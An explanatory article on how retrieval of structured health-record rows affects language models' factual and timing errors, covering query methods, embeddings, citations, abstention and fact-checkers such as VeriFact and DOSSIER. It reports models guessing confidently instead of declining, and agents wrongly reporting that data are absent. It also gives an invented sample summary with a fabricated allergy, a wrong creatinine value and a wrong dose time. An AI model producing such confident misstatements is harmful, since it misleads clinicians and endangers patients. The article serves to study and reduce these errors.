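# Grounding language models in structured clinical records: what retrieval does to factual and timing errors

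## Patient records as rows, and the errors a language model can make with them

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital or general practice keeps on each patient. Part of it is prose, such as admission notes, letters and discharge summaries. The rest, called the *structured record*, consists of many short coded entries, each with a date and usually a time, for things like blood results, drug orders and allergies. Each entry is a *row* in a database table that holds entries of the same kind.

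Hospitals have begun to give these records to language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that lets a doctor open a chat window inside a patient's record and ask for a summary. The doctor then reads a few paragraphs instead of several years of entries, but some statements in those paragraphs don't match the record. Giving the model the right rows before it writes might prevent some of these mismatches, though how many is still an open question.

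### What the rows hold

Much of the research uses MIMIC, a family of public hospital datasets from Boston without names or other identifying details. MIMIC-IV covers 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients between 2008 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). It has separate tables for laboratory values, orders and the doses that patients received. Each laboratory row identifies its test by a number, which another table defines. Trained staff assign diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, so these codes take longer to arrive. The free text (discharge summaries and radiology reports) is in a separate module.

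Rows and notes record the same events differently. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* pairs the structured date "14 September 2017" with the note "Earlier today Mr X experienced chest pain", and a code for insomnia with a sentence about shooting leg pain that disturbs the patient's sleep. The code is easier to search and count, but it omits the leg pain. *Accessing and utilizing clinical and genomic data* states the general tradeoff that structured data reduce ambiguity but limit what a clinician can express. Structured records can also include free text, such as remarks in the charts that hold vital signs.

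Rows capture only part of a patient's history. The often-repeated figure that 80% of health record data is free text comes from business data, according to Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*. They measured the overlap in the records of 1.8 million Dutch general-practice patients, using software that picked medical concepts out of the notes and matched them to the coded entries. They found a close match in the patient's notes for 42% of the coded concepts, but a close match among the codes for only 13% of the concepts in the notes. Visits for depression yielded nearly twelve concepts in text for every coded entry, while visits for diabetes yielded little more than one. These figures depend on a similarity score and on Dutch general practice, and would differ in an intensive care unit, where measurements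 are constant. Hospital codes have gaps too. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* cites a London audit during the COVID-19 pandemic that found only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses on their coded problem lists. A model that reads only rows can therefore repeat them accurately and still miss something the patient's doctors all know.

### Why a language model states things that are not so

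A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. It builds an answer by repeating that prediction, without looking up any facts. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) stress in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that, as a result, anyone checking the output will find accurate and invented statements equally fluent, with no reliable signal from the model of which is which.

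Language models can get dates wrong. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in autumn, when the birthday falls (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

Some falsehoods come from errors in the training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that flawless text would not cure the problem. Their argument goes through a simpler task: take a plausible statement and ask whether it is valid, yes or no. A language model assigns every statement a probability, so it can double as a sorter for this task, with "valid" as the verdict whenever the probability lies above a certain cutoff. Now test the sorter on a mixture, half of it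 valid statements and half random false ones. The rate of errors in the text that the model generates is at least about twice its rate of errors as a sorter. (The exact bound subtracts two terms. They are small when false statements far outnumber valid ones and the model's probabilities fit the text it learned from.)

A classifier can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, and each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the lower bound on the model's hallucination rate is roughly the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur only once, the model should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

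One patient's blood result on one morning is a harder case than a birthday, since it will normally not appear in the training text. A model without access to the record can only decline to answer or guess. The theorem applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training, and later stages can teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that they often teach this badly because developers select models by their scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Such tests also reward specific guesses, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn", and a model with this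 habit can turn a vague date into an exact one in a medical summary.

### Three kinds of material to retrieve

The obvious remedy is *retrieval augmentation*, in which software fetches material relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method, often shortened to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and used passages from Wikipedia as the material.

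When the right row is in its input, the model can read a blood result instead of recalling it. Reading is much easier, but models can still get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, a question that contains everything needed to answer it. In ten trials, the model answered only "2" or "3", although the correct answer is 1. Sharpton and colleagues say that retrieval changes which failures can occur. The model may misread the row, or the software may have fetched the wrong one.

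The kind of material the software fetches also matters. It can be the patient's own rows, the patient's notes, or outside knowledge that is the same for every patient. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, a review by Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), describes a system that used patients' notes to spot pulmonary hypertension. Search patterns written with a physician's help pulled snippets of text from each patient's record for the model to read. The system scored 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while decision rules devised by physicians scored 0.62. Another group in the review used outside knowledge, loading liver-disease guidelines into a searchable store.

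Most research on retrieval in medicine belongs to this last group. Across the 70 studies that Amugongo and colleagues reviewed, the main sources were the web, the PubMed index of research papers and a thesaurus of medical terms. A guideline may contain the right dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, but not whether a particular patient's kidneys are failing. Evidence that guidelines improve a model's answers to exam questions is therefore weak evidence that rows will keep its summaries true to the patient, and vice versa. The subject here is the patient's own rows, with notes and outside knowledge included for contrast.

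### One patient in seven rows

The table below shows an invented structured record as it stood at 10:00 on 4 March 2026. Each row gives the time an event happened and the time it entered the record, which can be hours or years apart.

| Row | Kind of entry | Content | Happened | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allergy | Penicillin; reaction: hives | 2011 (year only) | 3 March, 08:35 |
| 2 | Vital sign | Temperature 38.6 °C | 3 March, 08:15 | 3 March, 08:20 |
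| 3 | Laboratory result | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL | 3 March, 08:40 | 3 March, 09:50 |
| 4 | Medication order | Vancomycin 1,000 mg into a vein, every 24 hours | 3 March, 10:30 | 3 March, 10:30 |
| 5 | Medication administration | Vancomycin 1,000 mg given | 3 March, 11:45 | 3 March, 14:20 |
| 6 | Laboratory result | Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL | 4 March, 06:00 | 4 March, 07:10 |
| 7 | Diagnosis code | L03.115, cellulitis of right lower limb | 3 March (date only) | 4 March, 09:30 |

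Cellulitis is a skin infection, and vancomycin is an antibiotic that can injure the kidneys. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so the jump from 1.1 to 1.9 overnight means they are clearing much less of it than the day before.

Suppose a model produces this summary, with the faults marked in bold:

> On 3 March the patient had a temperature of 38.6 °C and cellulitis of the right leg. Creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL that morning and 1.2 mg/dL **(inaccuracy)** on the morning of 4 March. The patient is on vancomycin 1,000 mg every 24 hours and received a dose at 14:20 **(timing error)** on 3 March. The patient is allergic to sulfonamide antibiotics **(hallucination)** **(omission: the penicillin allergy)**.

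The first sentence is *grounded*, meaning that the retrieved record supports it (rows 2 and 7). Shah and colleagues call a statement without such support an *unsupported claim* and distinguish two kinds. A *hallucination* has no basis in the record, like the statement about sulfonamides, which no row mentions. An *inaccuracy* contradicts the record, as when a laboratory value is given as 5.0 but the record has 3.5, which is their example. Here, the inaccuracy is the value 1.2, which is 1.9 in row 6.

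An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact that the record contains and the output leaves out. The definition is limited to relevant facts because every summary leaves out most of the record. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which examines discharge instructions, counts only missing information that safe and effective care requires. Row 1 clearly meets that standard. If a doctor asked whether the patient had any drug allergies and the model answered that none were on record, the error would be a *false absence*, because the model would have denied the fact instead of leaving it out, as the summary does.

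A *timing error* is a date, time, duration or order of events that is invented, wrong or more exact than the record allows. A timing error can also belong to another category. The 14:20 in the summary is also an inaccuracy, because the dose was given at 11:45 and only charted at 14:20. If the summary had dated the penicillin reaction to June 2011, the month would have been an invention, because row 1 gives only the year. Timing errors have their own label because they are so common. Shah and colleagues reviewed faulty summaries by hand and found that most of the errors concerned the sequence of events, numeric values, who had performed an action, or the overall plan of care.

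*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" far more loosely, for any misleading medical content that a model generates. One of its examples is advice to prescribe amoxicillin, a penicillin, to a patient whose notes document a severe penicillin allergy. Under the narrower definition, this is not a hallucination, because the model ignored a documented fact but did not invent one. Such differences in definition probably help explain why *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites hallucination rates for medical summaries ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

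All of these labels compare a text with a record, and the record may be wrong. If a clerk had entered the penicillin allergy for the wrong patient, a summary that repeated it would be grounded but false.

### What each error can do to the patient

The wrong creatinine value may be the most dangerous error in the invented summary. A value of 1.2 looks normal. Row 6 is the only sign of kidney trouble, and the next dose of a drug that can injure the kidneys is due in an hour and three quarters.

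A doctor who believes the invented allergy will avoid a group of antibiotics that the patient could have taken, and may choose one that works less well. The harm is slow and undramatic, so nobody has much reason to question the entry. If someone copies the allergy from the summary into the allergy list, it becomes a row, and any later summary that repeats it will count as grounded.

A missed allergy can hurt the patient within minutes. A doctor who sees the 1.9 on the laboratory screen might decide to replace the vancomycin. Penicillin-type drugs are a common choice for cellulitis, and the summary gives no reason to avoid them. It lists a different allergy, which makes the list look complete. The patient might get hives again, or a reaction that closes the airway. The prescribing software may stop the order, because structured allergy entries like row 1 also trigger automatic alerts. But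 doctors do override alerts, and one who has just read that the allergy is to something else has a reason to do so.

The wrong dose time would delay the next dose by two hours and thirty-five minutes, from 11:45 to 14:20. For a once-daily drug, that delay probably has little effect, although doctors use the time of the last dose to interpret a vancomycin blood level. For a strong painkiller given every four hours, an error of the same size in the other direction could put two doses dangerously close together.

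Most errors are milder than these. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers of 100 emergency visits judged that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average can still include a few errors as serious as the missing penicillin allergy among many trivial ones.

The errors also differ in how easily a careful reader can catch them. Kim and colleagues note that medical errors of this sort are hard to recognise without expertise because they tend to use the right terms and a coherent logic. Even an expert has to check the summary against the record. A doctor can catch a wrong number or time by looking at the row, but has to search the whole record, including the notes, to be sure that an allergy was invented. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the doctor can find it only by reading the record that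 the summary was supposed to replace.

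## How rows are selected and given to the model

Suppose a doctor asks when the patient in the seven rows received the first dose of an antibiotic. Row 5 gives the answer, 11:45 on 3 March. A reply would look just as plausible with 10:30, when someone ordered the drug, or 14:20, when someone charted the dose. No row contains the word "antibiotic", so either the model or the software has to supply the fact that vancomycin is an antibiotic.

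Seven rows fit easily into a model's input, but real records are much longer. Patients in *FHIR-AgentBench*, a test built on MIMIC data (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), have about 9,000 entries each. A system has to select the few that matter, and there are five main ways to do it.

### Generated SQL or Python code

Most hospital databases accept queries in SQL, the standard database language. In *text-to-SQL*, the language model translates the doctor's question into a query and the database runs it. According to *SCARE* (2025), a test of such translations, this is still the most widely used method for questions about structured records. For the invented patient, whom we can give the number 17, the query might be:

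```sql
SELECT row_id, drug, happened
FROM administrations
WHERE patient_id = 17
  AND drug IN ('Vancomycin', 'Cefazolin', 'Ceftriaxone')
ORDER BY happened
LIMIT 1;
```

The query filters the table of given doses to the patient's antibiotics, sorts them by time and returns the earliest. The database does the sorting exactly, so the model only has to turn "row 5, vancomycin, 3 March 11:45" into a sentence.

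A mistaken query can run without an error message and return the answer to a slightly different question. The result is 10:30 if the query uses the table of orders instead of `administrations`, and 14:20 if it uses `entered` instead of `happened`.

Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *M3*, describe mistakes of this sort. Their system lets a language model inspect the tables of MIMIC-IV and query them, and they tried it on 100 answerable questions about a 100-patient sample. Claude Sonnet 4 got 94 right, and gpt-oss-20B, an open model small enough for a laptop, got 93. Asked for a patient's first specimen test after a certain date, gpt-oss-20B searched the laboratory table and named a clotting test. The right answer, a screen for the resistant bacterium MRSA, was in the microbiology table. Claude, asked for the change between a patient's last two blood pressures, compared the wrong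 pair and reported a rise of 8 instead of a fall of 9. Half of the ten questions that at least one model missed were simply ambiguous. (So is the doctor's question, which could mean the first dose of this admission or the first ever.)

The model can also write Python. Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive (2026) tested this in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction*. They drew 101 random patients from MIMIC-III, an older member of the MIMIC family, and merged four tables (patients, prescriptions, diagnoses and the names of the diagnosis codes) into one table of 274,022 rows and 23 columns. They wrote 30 questions of varying difficulty. Even an easy one, "What is the median age?", takes two steps because the table has dates of birth but no ages. Two small models from 2024 turned each question into code for Pandas, a Python library for tables,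 and wrote an answer from the result.

| Outcome over 30 questions | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code correct | 73% | 60% |
| Output exactly as expected | 50% | 3% |
| Human rating: satisfactory | 33% | 43% |
| Human rating: partially satisfactory | 40% | 7% |
| Human rating: not satisfactory | 27% | 50% |

Llama wrote correct code for 18 of the 30 questions, but only one of its outputs matched the expected answer exactly and half were unsatisfactory, so some correct code still led to unsatisfactory answers. Half of GPT-4o mini's outputs matched exactly, yet the raters found only a third fully satisfactory, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With only 30 questions, the gap between 22 and 18 correct programs could be due to chance.

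The merged table probably made the task harder. If a join pairs each of a patient's ten prescriptions with each of five diagnoses, that patient fills fifty rows, and code that takes the median age over rows counts the same age fifty times. The paper's sample questions are also about groups of patients, whereas a doctor at the bedside would ask about one. Rubio Jan and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini answered 78% of questions correctly in a separate 50-question test, but that test used passages from a single clinical note, so the result doesn't apply to table rows.

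### A FHIR query string

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format in which health systems exchange records. It calls each entry a *resource* and gives it a type, such as Observation or MedicationAdministration. A program requests resources with a short string, which a language model can write:

```
MedicationAdministration?patient=17&code=11124
  &effective-time=ge2026-03-03&_sort=effective-time&_count=1
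```

The string is a request for patient 17's earliest vancomycin dose on or after 3 March (`ge` means "greater than or equal to"). The number 11124 is the code for vancomycin in RxNorm, an American drug vocabulary. If the server finds the dose, it returns the equivalent of row 5.

Such strings often fail because they are too specific. If a hospital files vancomycin under its own number, the search will return nothing, and the model may then wrongly report that the patient has had no antibiotic. Lee and colleagues describe a real case in which a model searched for a breathing rate under its international code, found nothing because the dataset used a local code, and reported that no measurement existed.

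### A fixed retrieval tool and a code interpreter

A more cautious design takes the filtering out of the request. The model can call a tool that accepts only a patient and a resource type and returns everything of that type. It then writes code to search what came back:

```python
doses = get_resources(patient=17, type="MedicationAdministration")
found = [d for d in doses if d["drug"] in ANTIBIOTICS]
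first = min(found, key=lambda d: d["happened"])
```

The model supplies `ANTIBIOTICS`, a list of drug names. An *agent* is a language model that calls tools like this over one or more steps. The tool has high *recall* (it returns most of the relevant rows) and low *precision* (few of the rows it returns are relevant). Low precision matters less here than it would if the model had to read every row, because the code can discard the irrelevant ones.

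Here, the errors occur in the code. FHIR often keeps a drug's name in a separate resource, and the dose entry contains only a pointer to it. Code that looks for the name in the dose entry finds no antibiotics, even though the tool fetched the right entry. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent made this mistake when counting prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug, and found none when there was one. The agent can also request the wrong type of resource. If it requests MedicationRequest, the type for orders, it again gets the wrong time, 10:30.

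### Similarity search over rows turned into text

Most retrieval systems for documents use *embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search a patient's rows this way, software writes each row as a phrase, computes its embedding and stores it. When the doctor asks a question, the software embeds the question too and passes the closest rows to the model. For the first antibiotic dose, these might be:

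```
vancomycin 1,000 mg given, 3 March 2026 11:45
vancomycin 1,000 mg every 24 hours ordered, 3 March 2026 10:30
allergy: penicillin, reaction hives, 2011
```

A good embedding model places "vancomycin" near "antibiotic", so nobody had to list the antibiotics. But it has no good way to represent "first". If the patient stays for two weeks, there will be about fourteen dose rows that differ only in their dates. A search that returns the five closest rows may leave out the earliest, and the language model will then report the earliest of those five as the first dose.

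Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. They checked which answer each of 13 embedding models placed closer to the question. On average, the models chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to training, which rewards a model for matching overall meaning and seldom depends on exact figures. Their sentences came from finance, but a search for "creatinine above 1.5" has the same problem with rows 3 and 6, whose wording is identical apart from the values and times. Better training may help. *TabEmbed* (2026) presents an embedding model for tables that follows numerical conditions more closely than its baseline.

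Dates pose a further difficulty, which Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEMPS*. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings gives the same score if the question and the passage swap places, but swapping their time periods can change whether the passage answers the question. A passage about 2020 may well answer a question about one day in 2020, while a passage about that day is a poor answer to a question about the whole year. *TEMPS* adds a component that converts each time expression into an interval and scores the two directions differently. On a benchmark of passages with similar topics and different times, this raised the share of searches with the right passage in first place from 20%, the previous best, to 25%. The benchmark used ordinary texts, not hospital rows.

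A retrieval system can keep values and dates out of its embeddings. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) searches only the names of measurements, then fetches the most recent values by timestamp. It uses a separate time-aware score for other events.

### Loading the whole record after filtering

The remaining option is to skip the search and have the doctor pick a date range and some types of data. The software then puts everything that matches into the model's input. ChatEHR at Stanford works this way. If the doctor chose 3–4 March as the dates and medications and laboratory results as the types, the model would receive rows 3 to 6 and could read the time from row 5.

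The filter can exclude the answer even though there is no query that could be wrong. If the doctor selects only 4 March, the filter removes row 5 and the model receives no record of an antibiotic dose. A filter for the past year, applied to when events happened, would remove the 2011 penicillin allergy.

A record can also be too long for a model, which can read only a limited number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) at once. An average record in Lee and colleagues' test is about 3 million tokens in raw FHIR, and Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page mentions records of up to 20 million. Shah and colleagues describe how ChatEHR splits a record that exceeds the limit into chunks and processes them in parallel. If the chunks cover different weeks, each can have its own "first dose", and a later step has to compare them to find the earliest.

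### What gets lost when rows become text

Both similarity search and whole-record loading require software to write the rows out as text, and the model never sees anything the software leaves out. *PaReGTA* (2026), a method for representing patients as text, lists each visit's drugs in the order the table stores them, separated by semicolons. If a visit has diagnoses but no drugs, it writes "none" for the drugs. This means only that the table had no entry, but a model could easily treat it as meaning that the patient was on no medication. Stored order can also mislead. In the invented record, the cellulitis code arrived after the second creatinine result, so a list in order of entry would make the infection appear to come after the kidney trouble.

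*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) goes further to save space. One of its formats merges codes with the same meaning, keeps only the last three values of each common measurement, and adds default units and a label of low, normal or high. These choices are sensible for the paper's purpose, predicting what will happen to a patient, but riskier for a summary. After two more creatinine tests, the format would drop the value of 1.1, which is the evidence that the kidneys were working normally on 3 March. Default units are dangerous when a result comes from elsewhere. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, so row 6 would be 168, and the default unit would turn it into an impossible 168 mg/dL. Merging codes can also hide a difference between two tests that a specialist would want to see.

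A fuller version of row 6 would avoid most of this:

```
row 6 | lab | creatinine (LOINC 2160-0) | 1.9 mg/dL
  | happened 2026-03-04 06:00 | entered 2026-03-04 07:10
```

LOINC is an international list of codes for laboratory tests and measurements. This format is long, which is a major drawback when there are 9,000 rows.

### Citing the row

The fuller format also includes the row's identifier. If the model's answer cites row 5, the doctor can check 11:45 against that row in seconds, but only if the identifier is kept at every step. The SQL query above therefore selects `row_id`. A query for `MIN(happened)` alone would return the right time without showing which row it came from.

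Gao, Balu and colleagues describe Scout, a working system at Duke University's hospitals, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. It searches a patient's record with a set of specialised tools. Each tool keeps the unique identifiers of the entries it reads and passes them to the final answer, where every claim has a citation that links to the original data. ChatEHR also preserves this kind of metadata, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025).

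A citation can point to a real row that doesn't support the claim. "The first dose was at 10:30 (row 4)" would pass a check that row 4 exists and was retrieved, but row 4 is an order, which doesn't show that the dose was given. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, therefore scores identifiers and evidence separately. A simple rule checks the identifiers, and a language model judges whether the cited evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or leaves it unverifiable.

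Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) found a similar gap in *RSAT*, where they trained small models to cite cells from general tables at each step of their reasoning. The citations scored 0.992 out of 1 for validity but 0.826 for faithfulness, a measure of whether the evidence supports the reasoning. When citations were added after the reasoning was finished, fewer than 13% of attempts had the right format, so it seems better to have the model cite rows as it reasons.

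When the system wrongly reports that something is absent from the record, it has no row to cite. It can still show the query it ran, and a reader who knows the database might notice that the query searched the wrong table.

### How the errors combine

To answer correctly from the record, the model needs the right rows in its input and must read them correctly. If the right rows are found with probability *r*, and the model then reads them correctly with probability *g*, the probability of a correct answer from the record is *r* × *g*. When *r* is 0.7 and *g* is 0.8, this is 0.56. Out of 100 questions, 30 fail because the rows are missing and another 14 because the model misreads them.

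A model that never misread anything would raise the total only to 70, and perfect retrieval would raise it to 80. To be right nine times in ten, a system would need about 0.95 on both retrieval and reading. Fetching more rows raises *r* but can make the model misread more often, because it also brings in more irrelevant material. Some answers are also right by luck. If all 100 questions were yes-or-no and the model guessed whenever the rows were missing, it would get about 15 of the 30 questions with missing rows right and score about 71, although it had used the record correctly only 56 times.

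All of this assumes that the system always answers. The table below gives the results for the same 100 questions if it sometimes declines to answer, leaving out lucky guesses.

| What the system does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 56 | 44 | 0 | 44% |
| Declines in 20 of the 30 cases with missing rows | 56 | 24 | 20 | 30% |
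| Also withholds 26 other answers, 16 of them right | 40 | 14 | 46 | 26% |

Declining costs nothing when the software can tell that the rows are missing. Beyond that point, it also removes right answers.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. They had GPT-4o, by now an old model, answer 2,101 questions about MIMIC-III by writing SQL. Two small classifiers used the log of its reasoning, queries and results to estimate whether the answer would be correct. Adding the classifiers reduced the share of questions answered from 84% to 55% and raised the share of those answers that were right from 54% to 69%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 39 to 17 and right answers from about 45 to 38.

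How much a system should withhold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, from 1970. The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer loses one point and 0.9 if it loses nine. A system that is right 56% of the time, and has no way to tell which of its answers are right, should decline every question once a wrong answer loses more than about 1.3 points. With a nine-point penalty, Song and colleagues' classifiers withheld almost everything, because their estimate of *p* for GPT-4o passed 0.9 on only three questions.

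A model should decline any question that the database cannot answer. Al Attrach and colleagues put 100 such questions to gpt-oss-20B, and it declined 69. In 12 cases it ran a valid query but mislabeled the result, for example presenting event numbers as invoice numbers. In 15 it answered from general medical knowledge.

Mistakes like the 10:30 one are harder to catch because the query is valid and the result looks plausible. Song and colleagues found that their classifiers worked best on the two weakest models, whose logs were full of failed queries and quick fabrications. GPT-4o's failures looked more like its successes, and the researchers expect the warning signs to fade further as models improve.

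## How factual errors are counted

Anyone who wants to know whether retrieval reduces a model's errors first has to count them. The usual method is claim-level checking. A program splits the text into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that a reader can check as true or false by themselves. It searches the record for evidence on each claim, and then a person or another model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. For the faulty summary of the invented patient, the result looks like this:

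| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature 38.6 °C on 3 March | Row 2 | Supported |
| 2. Cellulitis of the right leg on 3 March | Row 7 | Supported |
| 3. Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL on the morning of 3 March | Row 3 | Supported |
| 4. Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL on the morning of 4 March | Row 6 (1.9) | Contradicted |
| 5. On vancomycin 1,000 mg every 24 hours | Row 4 | Supported |
| 6. Received a dose at 14:20 on 3 March | Row 5 (11:45) | Contradicted |
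| 7. Allergic to sulfonamide antibiotics | None | Not addressed |

"Contradicted" corresponds to an inaccuracy and "not addressed" to a hallucination. The omitted penicillin allergy doesn't appear in the table.

Three of the seven claims are wrong, an error rate of 43%. Three of the four sentences contain an error, so the rate by sentence is 75%. A program could also split claim 6 into "received vancomycin on 3 March" and "the dose was at 14:20". The first of these is true, so the rate by claim would drop to three in eight, or 38%, with no change to the text.

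### VeriFact and its agreement with doctors

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automated all three steps and compared the results with doctors' verdicts on the same statements. It used two versions of the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay, for each of 100 patients from MIMIC-III. A hospital doctor had written one version at the time, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, wrote the other from the patient's notes.

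The researchers split these texts into 9,108 atomic claims and, separately, into 4,182 whole sentences, giving 13,290 statements in total. In the doctors' versions, about a fifth of the sentences were instructions, questions or fragments that nobody could call true or false, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. But splitting text into atomic claims can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions that they had ruled out. From this, the software wrongly derived the claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eye.

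Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement after searching the patient's notes. The labelling took 1,618 hours. The majority label became the reference answer, and other doctors settled the 478 statements on which all three disagreed.

VeriFact cuts the patient's notes into facts in the same way and stores them as embeddings. For each statement, it fetches up to 50 of the closest facts and passes them to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge labels each statement "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed". The judge was again Llama 3.1 70B, so in half of the experiment the same model wrote and graded the text. In one summary about a man with an infected bile duct, the judge accepted 27 of 30 claims. It rejected a claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since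 the nurses' notes gave a procedure as the reason.

| Model-written summaries | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the first number is for sentences and the second is for atomic claims. VeriFact is also compared with a majority verdict, which removes most individual mistakes, while each clinician is compared with another clinician, who also makes mistakes.

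Clinicians' accuracy can be roughly estimated from how often they agree. Suppose there are only two labels, and each clinician is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This equals 88.5%, their agreement on atomic claims, when *q* is about 94%, so a typical clinician would match a perfect reference more often than VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation gives about 92% for sentences, close to VeriFact's result. On this estimate, VeriFact is about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on atomic claims, which is still impressive for a model from 2024.

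High overall agreement is also easy to reach when most statements are true. The clinicians agreed much less about errors. Among the model-written atomic claims that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", the average agreement between pairs was 34%. A two-to-one split among three people gives 33%, because one pair out of three agrees, so unanimous verdicts of "not supported" must have been rare. The selection lowers the figure by leaving out every claim that all three accepted. Even so, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 0 is no better than chance. The reference answers are therefore least reliable for the errors, which a checker is supposed to find.

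Part of the difficulty is telling "not supported" from "not addressed". In the bile-duct summary, the judge labeled a history of heart muscle disease "not supported", explaining that the notes didn't mention it, which is the definition of "not addressed". Merging the two labels raised VeriFact's agreement with the reference by 10 to 15 percentage points on the doctors' own summaries. The total number of unsupported claims reported by such a system is therefore more trustworthy than how it splits them into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

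### Checking claims against rows

VeriFact checks statements against notes, while *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks them against tables by turning each claim into an SQL query. Software first finds the medical terms in the claim and gives synonyms such as "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" the same code. A language model then receives the coded claim and the column headings, but none of the patient's data. It writes a query and specifies how many rows the query must return for the claim to be true. The database also holds millions of general facts, such as warfarin being a blood thinner, so the model doesn't have to list every drug.

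For the claim "The patient has received an antibiotic at least twice", the query on the invented patient's record returns only row 5. One row is fewer than two, so the verdict is "false", and the system shows the doctor row 5 as proof. If the query returns nothing, as it would for the sulfonamide allergy, the verdict is "not enough information", because things can happen without anyone recording them. A second dose could also have gone unrecorded, but the system does not allow for missing records once it has found a row.

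If the query fails to run, the verdict is also "not enough information", although fewer than 3% of queries failed in this way.

Zhang and colleagues tested DOSSIER on 4,250 claims, made by filling 20 templates with details from 100 MIMIC-III admissions. With Claude 2, a 2023 model, DOSSIER judged 75.1% of the claims correctly. Without the medical coding and the general facts, it judged 55.0% correctly. MedAlpaca 7B, a small medical model that read retrieved rows directly, judged 37.3% correctly. The researchers conclude that writing a query works better than reading the rows, but they compared a large commercial model writing queries with a much smaller model reading rows, so model size may explain much of the difference.

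#### Comparing four-part facts

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, do without a language model in the check. Their software turns the summary and the record into lists of four-part facts: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. Claim 4 of the invented summary and row 6 of the record become:

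```
claim:  (creatinine, laboratory value, 1.2 mg/dL, 4 March morning)
record: (creatinine, laboratory value, 1.9 mg/dL, 4 March 06:00)
```

For each claim, the software compares embeddings to find the closest fact in the record, then applies fixed rules to check whether the two are compatible. For example, if the entity and the attribute match but the values don't, the claim fails the numerical check. A claim that fails any of the six checks counts as not supported.

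| Check | What it flags | Example for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | A different value or unit | Creatinine 1.2 against 1.9 |
| Negation | One side affirms what the other denies | "No fever" against row 2 |
| Temporal | Events in a different order | Vancomycin started after the creatinine rose |
| Exclusivity | Two states that can't hold at once | "Nothing by mouth" and "eating normally" on one morning |
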